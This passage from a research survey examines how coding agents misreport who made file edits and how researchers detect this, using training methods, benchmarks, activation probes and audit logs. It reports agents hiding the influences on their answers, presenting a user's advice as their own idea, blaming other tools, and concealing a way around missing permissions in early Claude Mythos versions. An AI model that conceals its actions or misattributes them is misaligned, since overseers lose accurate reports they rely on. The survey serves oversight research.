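Zhou and colleagues tried two ways to make models' accounts more accurate. The first was to train the model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B learned to do this fairly well, reaching a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in its reasoning, but its final line stayed at 0.50. It could reason that the suggestion was shaping its answer and then tell the user that it had relied on nothing. The result was nearly the same when the researchers left the final line out of the training, so they hadn't simply taught the model to write "none". Anyone investigating an edit therefore has reason to read the agent's reasoning where possible, because it may contain an accurate account that the answer omits.

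Their second method, CREDIT, trains the model to write an accurate final line. After the model answers a question, the researchers measure the suggestion's influence with the four reruns and replace only the "RELIED ON" line with the correct one. They then train the model on its own answers with these corrections. Confession training, by contrast, asks the model for a separate account after the answer.

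Training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. The untrained model had concealed every influential suggestion on the test questions, and after training it missed 14% of them. It also wrongly named 14% of the suggestions that hadn't mattered, up from 1%. Three other models of similar size finished between 0.85 and 0.90. Training on shuffled labels left Qwen3-8B at 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough. Explaining the criterion in the instructions without training gave only 0.51.

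A model could score well by naming the user whenever its answer matched the suggestion. The researchers therefore looked separately at matching answers, where that shortcut can't work. Qwen3-8B improved on these answers as well, from 0.49 to 0.77. The training made the influence of suggestions visible, but the model still followed bad ones about as often as before.

The training transferred unevenly to other sources. The full version covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. It also helped with claims of expertise, which it hadn't included, but hardly helped with notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone made Qwen3-8B worse at reporting tool outputs, from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to name either the user or no source at all. This is a concern for coding agents, which get much of their information from tools.

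The same approach could teach agents to report edits. A developer wouldn't need reruns, because the harness records which tool call changed which file and could automatically correct the last line of an agent's report. But if every outside edit in training came from the user, the agent might learn to attribute to the user everything it hadn't done itself.

### The user's idea as the agent's own

*XYEval* finds a similar confusion in longer coding tasks, where agents adopted a user's planted advice and described it as their own idea. The researchers had a language model collect every sentence in which an agent claimed an idea or credited it to someone else, and then, in a second pass, check whether the idea was the planted one. They needed control runs without planted advice because agents fixing the same bug mention many of the same files and functions anyway.

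In one task, the user proposed changing a method called "stack", and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself". This is harder to defend than "I thought" in the login-form case, because it attributes the idea to a gut feeling when the conversation shows that the user proposed it. But a model may use the phrase just because programmers do.

In 54% to 89% of the cases of harmful compliance, depending on the model, the agent accepted the advice without examining it. The remaining cases included agents that expressed doubts but complied anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks normally and 75.5% with the bad advice added.

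An agent that mistakes the user's idea for its own may later apologise for a mistake that started with the user, who has little reason to correct the apology. The researchers' instructions to the judging model include a category for this reverse of false blame, "SelfBlame", in which the agent notices a mistake but blames its own code or tool call instead of the user's advice.

### When somebody else edits the files

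Besides giving advice in messages, users also change the code directly. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed a public collection of real coding sessions and found that 59% contained changes attributed to the user. They then built a test in which a simulated user edits the code while an agent is fixing a bug. The edits average about seven lines and look reasonable, but they conflict with the correct fix. When the agent reaches the relevant code, the harness applies an edit and sends a message presenting it as the user's. It tries this up to three times.

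When someone else's edits conflicted with the fix, the share of bugs fixed fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B dropped from 57.2% to 40.7%. Small edits that didn't conflict with the fix changed the share by only 0.1 points in the seven models tested, so the drop came from the conflict rather than from someone else editing the files.

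Tan and colleagues examined tasks that the model had previously solved but failed after the edits. In 63.3% of these failures, the user's conflicting code was still there at the end. Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures and more often replaced it with a wrong fix of its own, whereas MiniMax M2.5 revised or removed the user's edit in only 15.4% of its failures. An agent that kept the code may have deferred to the user or never noticed the change, and the final files look the same either way.

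For four models, the researchers also made the edits silently, and results fell by between 1.0 and 9.5 points. When a message told the agent who had made the change, one model did better than with silent edits and the other three did slightly worse. These differences are mostly small, so they aren't good evidence that messages do harm, but knowing who made an edit evidently didn't help these agents much in dealing with it.

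SWE-Touch doesn't measure whether agents attribute edits correctly. It scores the bugs fixed, the code kept and the commands agents ran after an edit, and in the main condition agents can tell from the message who made the edit. The silent condition comes closest to testing attribution, because an agent that has read the old code later finds different code in the same place, without explanation. Asking "did you write these lines?" at that point would turn SWE-Touch into a test of false credit. The harness also sends the user's message when the edit no longer fits the file and changes nothing, so researchers could see whether an agent checks that an edit it was told about actually happened.

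An agent that notices a change can also overreact to it. In *Agent trying to do git diff/git status*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user complains that GPT-5.2 began running these two commands at the end of nearly every task. The commands show uncommitted changes in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. According to the user, the agent mistook edits by the user or another agent for unintended changes and tried to revert them, even in unrelated parts of the project.

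The user asked that the agent not assume an outside edit "is a accident made by the current agent". If the user is right, the agent was wrongly taking responsibility for other people's work and then undoing it. But the post doesn't quote the agent, which may only have thought that the edits didn't belong to its task. The agent couldn't have learned who made the edits from Git's list, which shows only what has changed since the last commit. Cursor's staff replied that they hadn't seen this before and asked for a request ID, an example and a screenshot. One unconfirmed report isn't enough to tell whether the model, Cursor's instructions or the user's setup was the cause.

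### Whether models recognise their own text

An agent that has lost the record of an edit might still recognise the code as something it would write. Early studies disagreed about whether models can do this. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to tell their own text from that of people and other models, and that training made them very good at it. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent ability. Their models picked whichever answer they judged best. Laine and colleagues got mixed results, with some models clearly above chance.

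Models also did poorly on open questions about authorship in a later paper, *Know Thyself?* (2025). They read texts from ten models and said whether they had written each one. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and most models did worse than that. They hardly ever answered "yes", so they missed nearly all of their own texts, although the few they did claim were usually theirs. When they had to name which of the ten models had written a text, their accuracy was close to chance. A habit of denying authorship would explain these results at least as well as an inability to recognise it.

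A test of this kind measures whether a model can recognise its own text without remembering writing it. *AwarenessBench* (2026) has a model continue a short opening from a human text, then shows it that continuation alongside the human one and asks which it wrote. The benchmark's description calls this "amnesic authorship attribution", because the model can rely only on patterns in the text. The timeout edit has practically no such patterns. Anyone can type 300, so an agent that no longer has a record of its tool call can't recognise the edit by its style.

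G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for recognition that a model doesn't put into words. They measured entropy, which expresses how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain. Five large models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own. For Llama-3.1-70B, which they tested in several formats, this held even when its text appeared in the user's turn, and the gap was largest in the model's own turn. In the smallest models, with about two billion parameters, the effect was almost absent.

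A model's own text consists of words to which it assigned high probability, so we should expect the model to be more certain about what comes next after that text. G. and Lindsey find evidence that a lack of surprise drives part of the effect. The model may therefore treat its own text differently without representing that it wrote it.

They also asked Llama directly whether somebody else had written the start of its answer. After a prompt such as "Think of a food", they inserted the start of an answer about haggis and let the model continue before it reported. In five of eight subject areas, the model reliably reported short insertions correctly, with probabilities from 0.56 to 0.99. They could reverse its report by altering its stored data about the prompt after it had finished answering, which suggests that the model compares the text with its original intention only when it has to report.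 The comparison used a different internal mechanism from the one behind the drop in entropy.

These experiments used short chats with older models. G. and Lindsey point out that an agent's context mixes its own words with tool outputs and file contents, and they don't know how recognition works there. If the explicit check depends on an intention stored with the user's request, compacting the context would presumably remove that intention.

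### How a model can favour work that it doesn't claim

The leniency and recognition tests give the model different information, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. GPT-5 is more lenient towards its own broken patches, apparently because something marks them as its own, yet most models say "no" when asked whether they wrote a text. In the leniency test, the patch appears in the model's own turn, directly after the request that led to it. *Know Thyself?* presents the text without any such history, so the model has only the text's style to judge by.

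Rating a patch and answering "did you write this?" also require different things of the model. It can rate a patch higher because the patch is familiar and agrees with the rest of the turn, without working out who wrote it. It does have to work that out to answer the question, and other factors can affect its answer, such as a general reluctance to claim authorship. The two mechanisms that G. and Lindsey found make it more plausible that rating and recognition are separate. However, they studied different models and tasks, so they haven't shown that the same mechanisms cause lenient ratings.

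An agent could therefore rate its own 300-second timeout as sensible and still blame the formatter for it. The high rating wouldn't prove that the agent knows it made the edit. In an intact session, the agent can read the tool call, so it doesn't need to recognise the edit by its style. If it still denies the edit, poor style recognition doesn't explain the denial.

Leniency could also lead to false blame indirectly. Suppose the agent overrates its own change to the timeout, and the web service then starts to hang. If the agent has already judged the timeout to be sound, it will look for the fault elsewhere, perhaps in the network or in something the programmer did. It might freely admit to the edit but would still be wrong about what caused the failure. No experiment has tested whether each of these steps leads to the next.

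### A direct experiment on edits

None of these experiments has an agent edit a file and then say who edited it. Such an experiment would need to vary who made the edit while keeping the resulting file the same. Researchers could choose a task in which the agent almost always makes the same edit, such as raising the timeout to 300, and save that edit. The agent would make the edit itself in half of the runs, while in the rest the harness would silently apply the saved edit on behalf of a simulated user before the agent reached that step. The programmer would then ask, "Who changed this timeout?"

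The agent has to make the edits itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, the effect often vanished when another model had produced the action, so researchers who write edits into an agent's history could hide the behaviour they are looking for. Longer edits would also need a control in which the simulated user writes code in a different style from the agent's, in case the agent uses style to decide which code is its own.

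The other conditions that matter most are whether compaction has removed the tool call from the context and whether the edit worked. The edit itself must stay the same, so the researchers should vary the outcome by changing the service, which would tolerate long timeouts in some runs and hang in others. Once these effects are known, later versions could add an accusation, a misleading notice from the harness, or a formatter that is really installed.

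Counting false blame alone would be misleading, as the models that always answer "no" demonstrate. An agent that never claims an edit makes no errors about the user's edits and gets all of its own wrong. The researchers should therefore report at least two rates:

$$\text{false blame} = P(\text{names another cause} \mid \text{agent made the edit}),$$

$$\text{false credit} = P(\text{claims the edit} \mid \text{user made the edit}).$$

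Researchers should count "I can't tell" answers separately. "I can't tell" is a poor answer when the tool call is still visible to the agent and a good one after compaction, unless the agent could have looked up the history and didn't try. Researchers should therefore allow tool use before the answer in every run or in none, and record what the agent checks.

Researchers should also ask the agent to rate the edit, in a separate copy of the session. This would show whether the agent mostly disowns edits it rates badly or is just as likely to disown edits it rates well.

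The experiment would need roughly 1,750 sessions to detect an effect if compaction doubled the rate of false blame from 5% to 10% (both numbers are invented). Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 435 sessions with the tool call and 435 without. Splitting each group evenly between edits that worked and edits that failed gives four conditions of about 220 sessions, and the matching runs with the user's edits double the total. Asking one session the same question a hundred times can't replace separate sessions, because it would only show how much the answer varies in that session.

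## Evidence from inside the model

Such an experiment would show how often agents blame something else for their own edits, but not whether they represented the truth when they did. Lying, unlike confabulating, requires the model to represent the truth while stating something else. Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can look for that representation. Nobody seems to have done so for false blame, but several experiments are closely related.

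### Activations and probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are its activations. Researchers treat each list as a vector, $h$, and can train a simple classifier, a linear probe, to read one fact from it. They collect activations from texts where they know the fact, such as whether an agent was about to change a file. Then they find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make the score

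$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

high when the fact holds and low when it doesn't, and test the probe on texts that played no part in its training.

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but the model may not use it. G. and Lindsey could read a model's uncertainty about its next token from its activations. But when they pushed the activations towards a different level of uncertainty, the model's actual uncertainty hardly changed.

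This limits what a probe could show about the timeout. If the tool call is still in the context, the model has read it, so its activations probably contain some trace of the edit even if the model has confused who made it. To show that the model is lying, researchers would need evidence that it represents the edit as its own when it blames the formatter. They would also need to know whether the answer depends on that representation, which they can test by checking whether altering the activations changes the answer.

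### Words placed in a model's mouth

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a test of this kind on single words in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). A user shows Claude a sentence and asks what word comes to mind, but Lindsey writes Claude's answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically call it an accident, which is correct in the sense that they never chose the word.

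Lindsey then made it look, internally, as if the model had been thinking of bread. He recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} h_i.$$

He added a multiple of this vector to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the inserted word, without changing the text. Claude Opus 4.1 then said more often that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason the word had come to mind.

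He repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. The share of answers that called the word an accident fell significantly when he added the vector at layers slightly past the middle of the model. He plots these shares but doesn't give the numbers in the text. The effect depended on which word's vector he added and when. Adding the vector after the inserted word, on the user's question, had no similar effect. To compare models, he measured the drop from either the share with no vector or the share with an unrelated word's vector, whichever was lower. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones.

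So besides rereading an output, these models also seem to compare it with what their earlier activations suggest they were about to say, and accept it as intended if the two match. In a later experiment by G. and Lindsey, altering a model's stored data about the prompt reversed its report. This supports the same conclusion, though the two studies aren't fully independent because Lindsey worked on both.

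The vector may simply have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, so that "bread" became a sensible reply. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence correctly and still connect it with the wrong topic. He acknowledges that his vectors may carry meanings other than the intended one.

The user's question also concerns intention. A model that calls "bread" an accident still admits to having said it, so this is evidence about a behaviour related to false blame. But it suggests one way an honest agent could disown its own work. Random sampling sometimes makes a model produce a token it considered unlikely. If the model later compares that token with its earlier expectations, it may find a mismatch and conclude that something else was responsible. This conjecture would better explain why a model denies an action than why it blames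 a formatter.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related ability, that of telling inserted or edited assistant messages from untouched ones. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues point out that many safety tests attribute text to a model that it didn't write, and that a model which notices this and acts on it could undermine the results. This is another reason to let the agent make its own edits in a study of false blame.

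### Replications and a critique

Most of the follow-up work in 2026 concerns another of Lindsey's experiments. He told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, did so in some trials, and asked whether they noticed anything. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. This rate applies to injected concepts, not inserted words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to notice one.

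Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the effect in large open-weight models, which could tell that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises similar evidence that models often make up the concept after detecting an anomaly. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the result depended heavily on the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B scored 75.2% with no background document and 37.9% with one that explained how introspection might work. Such a document helped Qwen-32B.

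A coding agent might make a similar error. It could detect that a line in a file isn't what it expected, have no information about why, and then name the cause that programmers usually name. No study has tested this on edits.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these experiments show self-monitoring. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that detects only unusual states would look introspective. Singh et al. added trials in which the prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The test couldn't be repeated on Lindsey's models because people outside Anthropic can't access those models' activations.

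*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes another worry, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. An intervention may produce an accurate report without going through the internal state that the report describes. They consider the detection of injected thoughts the strongest existing test against this, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. This argument applies less well to the inserted-word test, where the model has to decide whether it meant to say "bread", because the vector is about bread.

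Lindsey's observation still holds, since changing earlier activations did change whether Opus accepted a word. But the critique weakens the inference from this result to a general ability to know what one has done. An agent might pass the inserted-word test and still be unable to tell reliably which edits were its own.

### How models represent the speaker

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) finds that models identify a speaker more by the style of the text than by its label. This could help explain Dwyer's first case, in which Claude Code wrote a sentence that sounded like a user's and then attributed it to him.

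A model's activations also differ between its own words and another model's. G. and Lindsey had one model read conversations in the same format, changing only whether the assistant's turns were written by the model itself or by a small Qwen model. The activation patterns that tracked surprise and uncertainty lay in almost unrelated directions for the two sources. The activations therefore contained information about who wrote the turns, even though the labels were the same. The test doesn't show that the model could have stated who wrote them.

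Training affects how much the label matters. G. and Lindsey compared successive versions of the open model OLMo-3 32B, measuring how confidently each continued its own text and other models' text. Before any training as an assistant, the model was essentially as confident on other models' text as on its own. After training on example answers, it was more confident on its own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text without labels. Two agents could therefore react differently to the same mislabelled message if their training differed.

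### Reading a file change before the command exists

*Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written* tests whether a probe can tell that a coding agent is about to change an existing file. Sarfati ran the experiment at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The agent worked on real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and could act only through shell commands. In 200 sessions it had to fix the bug, and in 100 it had to investigate without modifying any existing file.

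After every command, the harness compared the project's files with a snapshot from the start of the session. The agent issued 7,914 commands, and 546 of them changed or removed a file that had existed at the start. The probe read the activations at the token that opens a tool call, before the model had written the tool's name or any of the command.

Most of the changes came from short Python programs, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting upcoming Python code. Sarfati therefore paired nearly every overwrite with a harmless command of the same type, from a similar point in a different session. He trained the probe on eight software projects and tested it on four others. It reached an AUROC of 0.986 and scored the overwrite higher than the harmless command in 97.7% of the pairs.

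An earlier version shows why the pairing was necessary. In that version, the agent had a separate editing tool and used it for 561 of 579 overwrites. The probe scored 0.981, but a prediction based only on which tool the agent was about to use scored 0.959, so the probe had mostly learned to predict the tool.

Sarfati also compared the later probe with methods that read the agent's reasoning. The agent had written none before 55% of the test commands. On the other 156 commands, 64 of which changed files, the results were:

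| Method | Reads | AUROC | Overwrites caught, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations | 0.994 | 62 |
| Word-count classifier | Reasoning | 0.893 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | Reasoning | 0.893 | 6 |
| Weighted keyword list | Reasoning | 0.786 | – |
| Fixed keyword list | Reasoning | 0.635 | – |

In the last column, each method may raise about one false alarm among the 92 harmless commands. This limit is hard on the text readers because, before a few of the harmless commands, the agent's reasoning included plans for an edit that then failed. Still, the reasoning often left out what the probe could detect. In one session, the agent ran an editing script in the wrong folder, so nothing changed. In its next reasoning, the agent discussed only the folder mistake and ended with "Rerun without that." The judge estimated a 20% chance that the command would change a file, but the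 probe flagged it, and the command changed three files.

The probe seems to track an intention to edit more than the result on disk. Its false alarms were mostly attempted edits that failed, and the overwrites it missed were mostly indirect, such as those made by a script the agent ran. It might therefore also miss a change caused by the agent's build command starting a formatter, as in the variant of the timeout example.

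The agent never broke the instruction to leave files alone, so every overwrite in the study was permitted. Sarfati's results don't show whether the probe would work on an agent that edits a forbidden file and intends to hide the edit.

### Whether the signal is still there when someone asks

For commands that followed written reasoning, Sarfati took a probe trained at the token just before the tool call and applied it to earlier tokens. It scored 0.96 one token earlier, 0.92 four tokens earlier and 0.77 sixteen tokens earlier, so the signal builds up shortly before the command. Sarfati didn't question the agent about its edits afterwards, and nobody has measured how the signal develops over the hundreds of turns that may come before a programmer's question.

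A model's activations at a given token depend only on its parameters and the text up to that token. As long as the full text of the session stays in the context, the model can therefore draw on its activations from the moment of the edit when it answers, whether they are stored or recomputed. Lindsey's experiment suggests that Opus 4.1 draws on earlier activations in this way for a single word one turn later. If the harness has discarded the reasoning that came before the tool call, the recomputed activations will differ somewhat from the originals. If compaction has removed the tool call, the model can't draw on the activations from the edit at all.

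An investigator who has the model's weights and the exact text it received may still be able to rerun the model up to the tool call and apply the probe, even months later. This would show what the agent was about to do at the time of the edit, but not what information it had when it blamed the formatter.

For that, researchers would need a probe that reads the activations just before the model answers "Who changed this timeout?" They could train it on sessions in which either the agent or a simulated user had made the same edit. High accuracy in ordinary sessions would prove little, because the transcript shows who made the edit. Singh and colleagues found this problem in earlier studies where models had seemed to report on their own activations. Classifiers given only the input did at least as well as the models.

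The probe would be most informative in sessions where the agent blames the formatter. If it identifies the agent as the author in those sessions, the model still has a record of authorship. The agent may then be lying, or its answer may not draw on that record, much as the uncertainty signal that G. and Lindsey could read barely affected the output. If the probe finds no such record, confabulation becomes more likely, though the probe may have failed to detect a record that exists.

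### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview uses measurements of the model's internals to examine suspected concealment during agentic work. It analyses two cases under the heading "Instances of covering up wrongdoing", one involving a way around missing permissions and the other involving access to the correct answer to a task. Anthropic says that early internal versions of the model took the problematic actions it describes, so these cases are weaker evidence about the version it gave to its partners. Concealment also counts as false blame only if the model blames something else.

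Analyses like these often rely on features, which are patterns in the model's activations that researchers name after the kind of text where they are most active. Suppose an agent edits a file without permission and gives a harmless-sounding explanation, but a feature named "concealment" is active during the edit. The active feature would be a reason to distrust the explanation, and readers of the transcript could not see it.

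But the feature's name is the researchers' interpretation. The same feature might be active when a model reads about hidden files, or when it considers hiding something and decides against it. Anthropic's card has a section on the "dual role" of features associated with transgressive actions, which suggests that their activity has no single meaning. Researchers would get better evidence than the name by strengthening or suppressing the feature and testing whether this makes the model hide more or less.

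Published cases are also selected. Anthropic monitors activations across many training transcripts, and any search that large will turn up some striking coincidences. If, for illustration, a feature is wrongly active in one of every 10,000 innocent transcripts, a search of a million innocent transcripts will find about a hundred such cases. To judge a single case, a reader would need to know how often the same feature is active during authorised edits with equally harmless explanations.

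## Finding out who made a change from logs and process state

A programmer can often find out who changed the timeout from ordinary records on the computer, without looking at the model's activations, though most of these records are weaker evidence than people assume.

### What each record can prove

The harness's log of tool calls is the first place to look, because it can contain both the agent's request and the result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, says that a record of a tool call needs to include the tool, its schema (the expected format of the inputs), the arguments, the result, and whatever later used that result. An edit's arguments include the new text, so these logs can be detailed enough to rebuild lost work. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, a developer found 7 commits where there should have been about 32, after Claude Code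 had rewritten the project's Git history. The rewrite had also altered the backup branch, so the developer recovered the code from Claude Code's logs. Logs are less informative for shell commands, because a command like "run the build" doesn't list the files that the build changed.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. If two SHA-256 hashes match, the contents are for practical purposes identical, so a hash can prove that a file still holds what an edit left there, but not who made the edit. Modification times are weaker evidence. They cover only the last write, any program with access to the file can set them to a false value, and they change even when a program writes back the same contents. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that hashes the files its agent touches and doesn't accept an unchanged size and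 modification time as proof that a file is unchanged.

Git's diff command doesn't show who changed a line. Each commit records an author and a committer, and the `git blame` command lists a name beside each line. Git takes these names from the settings of the account that runs the commit. An agent normally works under the programmer's account, so its edits carry the programmer's name. Some harnesses add a line to the commit message that credits the model as co-author, but that line is ordinary text and covers the whole commit, which may also include edits the programmer typed.

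Git also keeps a reflog, a local list of each time a branch, or the project's current position, moved to another commit. Saving a file doesn't add an entry. An entry such as "reset: moving to origin/main" records the time, the operation and, again, an account name, but not the process that ran it.

Configuration files for hooks and formatters show what should run and when, but not whether it ran. The list of installed programs can help rule out a tool, but a tool missing from the list may still have made the edit. Somebody may have removed it since, an editor extension can contain its own formatter, and some commands download a tool and run it once without adding it to the list.

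A process is a running program, and the process list shows only the processes running at the moment someone looks at it. A formatter that finished in 50 milliseconds at 14:07 won't appear in a list taken at 15:09. Repeated checks can still miss short processes. If a process lasts $d$ seconds and an investigator checks every $T$ seconds, with $d < T$, the chance of catching it is $d/T$. Checks every 0.1 seconds catch a 20-millisecond process one time in five.

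A file watcher misses fewer changes, but the standard notifications on Linux and macOS contain a path and an event type, with no process number. Operating-system audit logs can include that number. On Linux, an administrator can set the audit system to watch a file or folder and record each process that opens a file there for writing, along with the program, the account and the number of the parent process that started it.

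A lighter tool can do the same job if someone runs it while the changes are happening. In *Cursor keeps re-writing many files in my project for no apparent reason*, a Cursor user reports that about a hundred files were being rewritten every five minutes with identical contents, so a diff would have shown nothing. The Linux tool fatrace, which prints the process behind each file access, showed that Cursor's main process was writing the files. This ruled out a development server, a shell script and a task runner. It didn't explain why Cursor was rewriting the files, though the post suggests that the saved checkpoints of the agent's work were the likely cause.

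Both kinds of tracing have to be on before the change happens. They also don't record what the process wrote, so an investigator still needs a hash or a diff.

### The order of an investigation

1. Fix the exact change and its time window. Write down the old and new text, the last record that contains the old text and the first that contains the new. Convert all times to one time zone, since logs often use different ones.
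2. List every process that could have written to the file in that window. Besides the agent's harness, this includes editors, other agents, build tools, programs that synchronise folders, scheduled jobs, and anything the programmer built and left running.
3. Test the tool that the agent blamed. Does it exist on this machine, did it run in the window, and could it have produced this change? To answer the last question, run it on a copy of the old file.
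4. Find the process that wrote to the file, then its parent, and continue upwards to a command from a person or an agent. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so match each number with a start time.
5. Classify the attribution as supported, unsupported or contradicted.

Listing the candidates before testing the agent's story matters because starting from the story narrows the search. Someone who starts by asking whether the formatter made the change may rule it out and then blame the next program that comes to mind.

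An attribution is supported if the records connect the named party to the write. It is contradicted if they connect the write to someone else, or show that the named tool was absent, wasn't running or couldn't have made the change. Otherwise it is unsupported, which doesn't mean it is false. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) similarly allows three results when checking whether an agent followed a rule: "comply", "violate" and "undecidable". It proves that one missing field can make the result undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, if only the programmer may edit the settings file, a log of ten thousand writes that doesn't record the process or account can't show whether anyone broke that rule.

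They also point out that a step missing from a log may not have happened or may just not have been recorded. Supporting the claim "the formatter didn't run" therefore requires a log that would have recorded the formatter if it had run.

### The timeout, with times and process numbers

Suppose an audit rule was already monitoring the settings folder and process starts when the agent changed the timeout. The values below are invented, and the hashes are cut to their first four characters.

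| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 13:40:16 | Editor history | The programmer last saves the settings file |
| 14:02:11 | Git | Last commit; timeout is 30 |
| 14:07:05.210 | Harness log | The agent reads the file; timeout is 30, hash 8f3a |
| 14:07:32.418 | Harness log | Edit call: replace 30 with 300 |
| 14:07:32.431 | Audit log | Process 4127 opens the file for writing; parent is 4090 |
| 14:07:32.433 | File system | Modification time of the file |
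| 14:07:32.440 | Harness log | Edit succeeded; hash c41d |
| 14:07:33.102 | Audit log | Process 4127 starts process 4188, the test runner |
| 15:09:20 | Investigator | Timeout is 300, hash c41d |

The old value was last recorded at 14:07:05 and the new one was first recorded at 14:07:32, so the change happened within a window of about 27 seconds. The diff contains one changed line. The file's hash at 15:09 matches its hash from just after the edit, so the file the programmer is asking about has the same contents as it did then.

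Three programs might have made the change. The programmer's editor, process 3310, was running throughout but didn't open the file for writing during the time window. The test runner started after the write. The only remaining candidate is the harness, process 4127.

Every check counts against the formatter explanation. The machine has no formatter, the package manager's history shows no recent removal, and the editor has no formatting extension. The audit log shows no formatter starting in the time window. Even if one had started, it would not have changed the number.

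The parent, process 4090, is the command-line shell in which the programmer started the harness, but this doesn't make the programmer the author of the change. Nor does the write by process 4127, the harness, prove that the agent was the author, because a harness may also run commands that the user types into it and background jobs of its own. The tool call settles the question because it came from the model and specified exactly this change, and the write followed 13 milliseconds later. This evidence supports "the agent changed it" and contradicts "the formatter changed it."

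### When the build starts a formatter

In the variant where the machine has a formatter, the audit log might show that process 4127 started the build (process 4201), the build started the formatter (process 4203), and the formatter then opened the settings file for writing.

The evidence now supports "The formatter changed the indentation." But the chain of parent processes leads back to the agent's request to run the build, which contradicts "I had nothing to do with it." Nian and colleagues distinguish the immediate executor from the chain behind it, which can run from a user through an agent to a tool and an outside service. They found that software that intercepts tool calls records the executor more reliably than the chain. Process numbers can't establish how much responsibility the agent bears for the indentation.

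The chain of parent processes is also easy to lose. When a parent process ends before its child, Linux assigns the child a new parent, so someone who looks up the parent later may find a system process that had nothing to do with the change. An audit entry made at the time of the write keeps the original parent's process ID.

If the timeout and the indentation changed in the same minute, one diff may contain changes from two sources. The investigator can restore the old file in a separate folder and run the formatter on it. If the formatter changes the indentation but leaves the timeout at 30, something else changed it to 300. However, the formatter may behave differently in this test if someone has changed its settings since the original edit.

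### When there is no audit log

Most personal computers don't record every file write, but the harness log may still be enough to show who changed the timeout. It contains the request to replace 30 with 300, confirmation that the edit succeeded, and a hash that matches the file. The programmer could have made this change only if the edit failed and the log wrongly recorded a success.

The log is less useful if the agent changed the file through a shell command. Brueckner and colleagues handle this by comparing the working folder before and after each command. Their software labels a link between a step and a file "observed" if a tool named the file or the comparison revealed the change. It lowers the label to "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have made the change instead. A link that only the model asserted is labelled "declared". A coding harness could use the same labels, so an agent's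 claim that "the formatter did it" would remain "declared" unless other evidence supported it.

The method has gaps. When a folder has more than 20,000 files, the software marks the step as too large to compare fully. It reconstructs helper agents' work afterwards from their own records. It doesn't yet record which programs were installed, so this log couldn't show whether the machine had a formatter at the time of the edit.

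If the harness log is gone too, the investigator has only a modification time, a Git diff and some people's memories. Nian and colleagues describe a way to identify which agent wrote a text from the text alone, by hiding a statistical signal in a model's choice of words as it writes. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. This fell to 22% to 24% when the researchers stripped out all agent identifiers. The timeout is a single number, which is far too short to carry such a signal, so the investigator would probably be right to conclude that they can't tell who changed it.

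### When two agents share the folder

Two agents in separate harnesses have separate process numbers, so an investigator can distinguish them in an audit log. Subagents inside one harness may share a process, in which case the investigator can distinguish them only by an identifier in the harness's own log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping such records consistent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that starts and coordinates the agents.

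Sharing a folder also makes honest mistakes more likely. Suppose one agent changes the timeout from 30 to 300 while another holds an older copy of the file. The second agent adds a setting and saves the whole file, which puts the timeout back to 30. If asked about the timeout, it might say that it only added a setting. Its tool call shows that it also wrote the old timeout, but it had no reason to notice that line. A harness notice that the file had changed would have warned the second agent, but wouldn't have identified who changed it.

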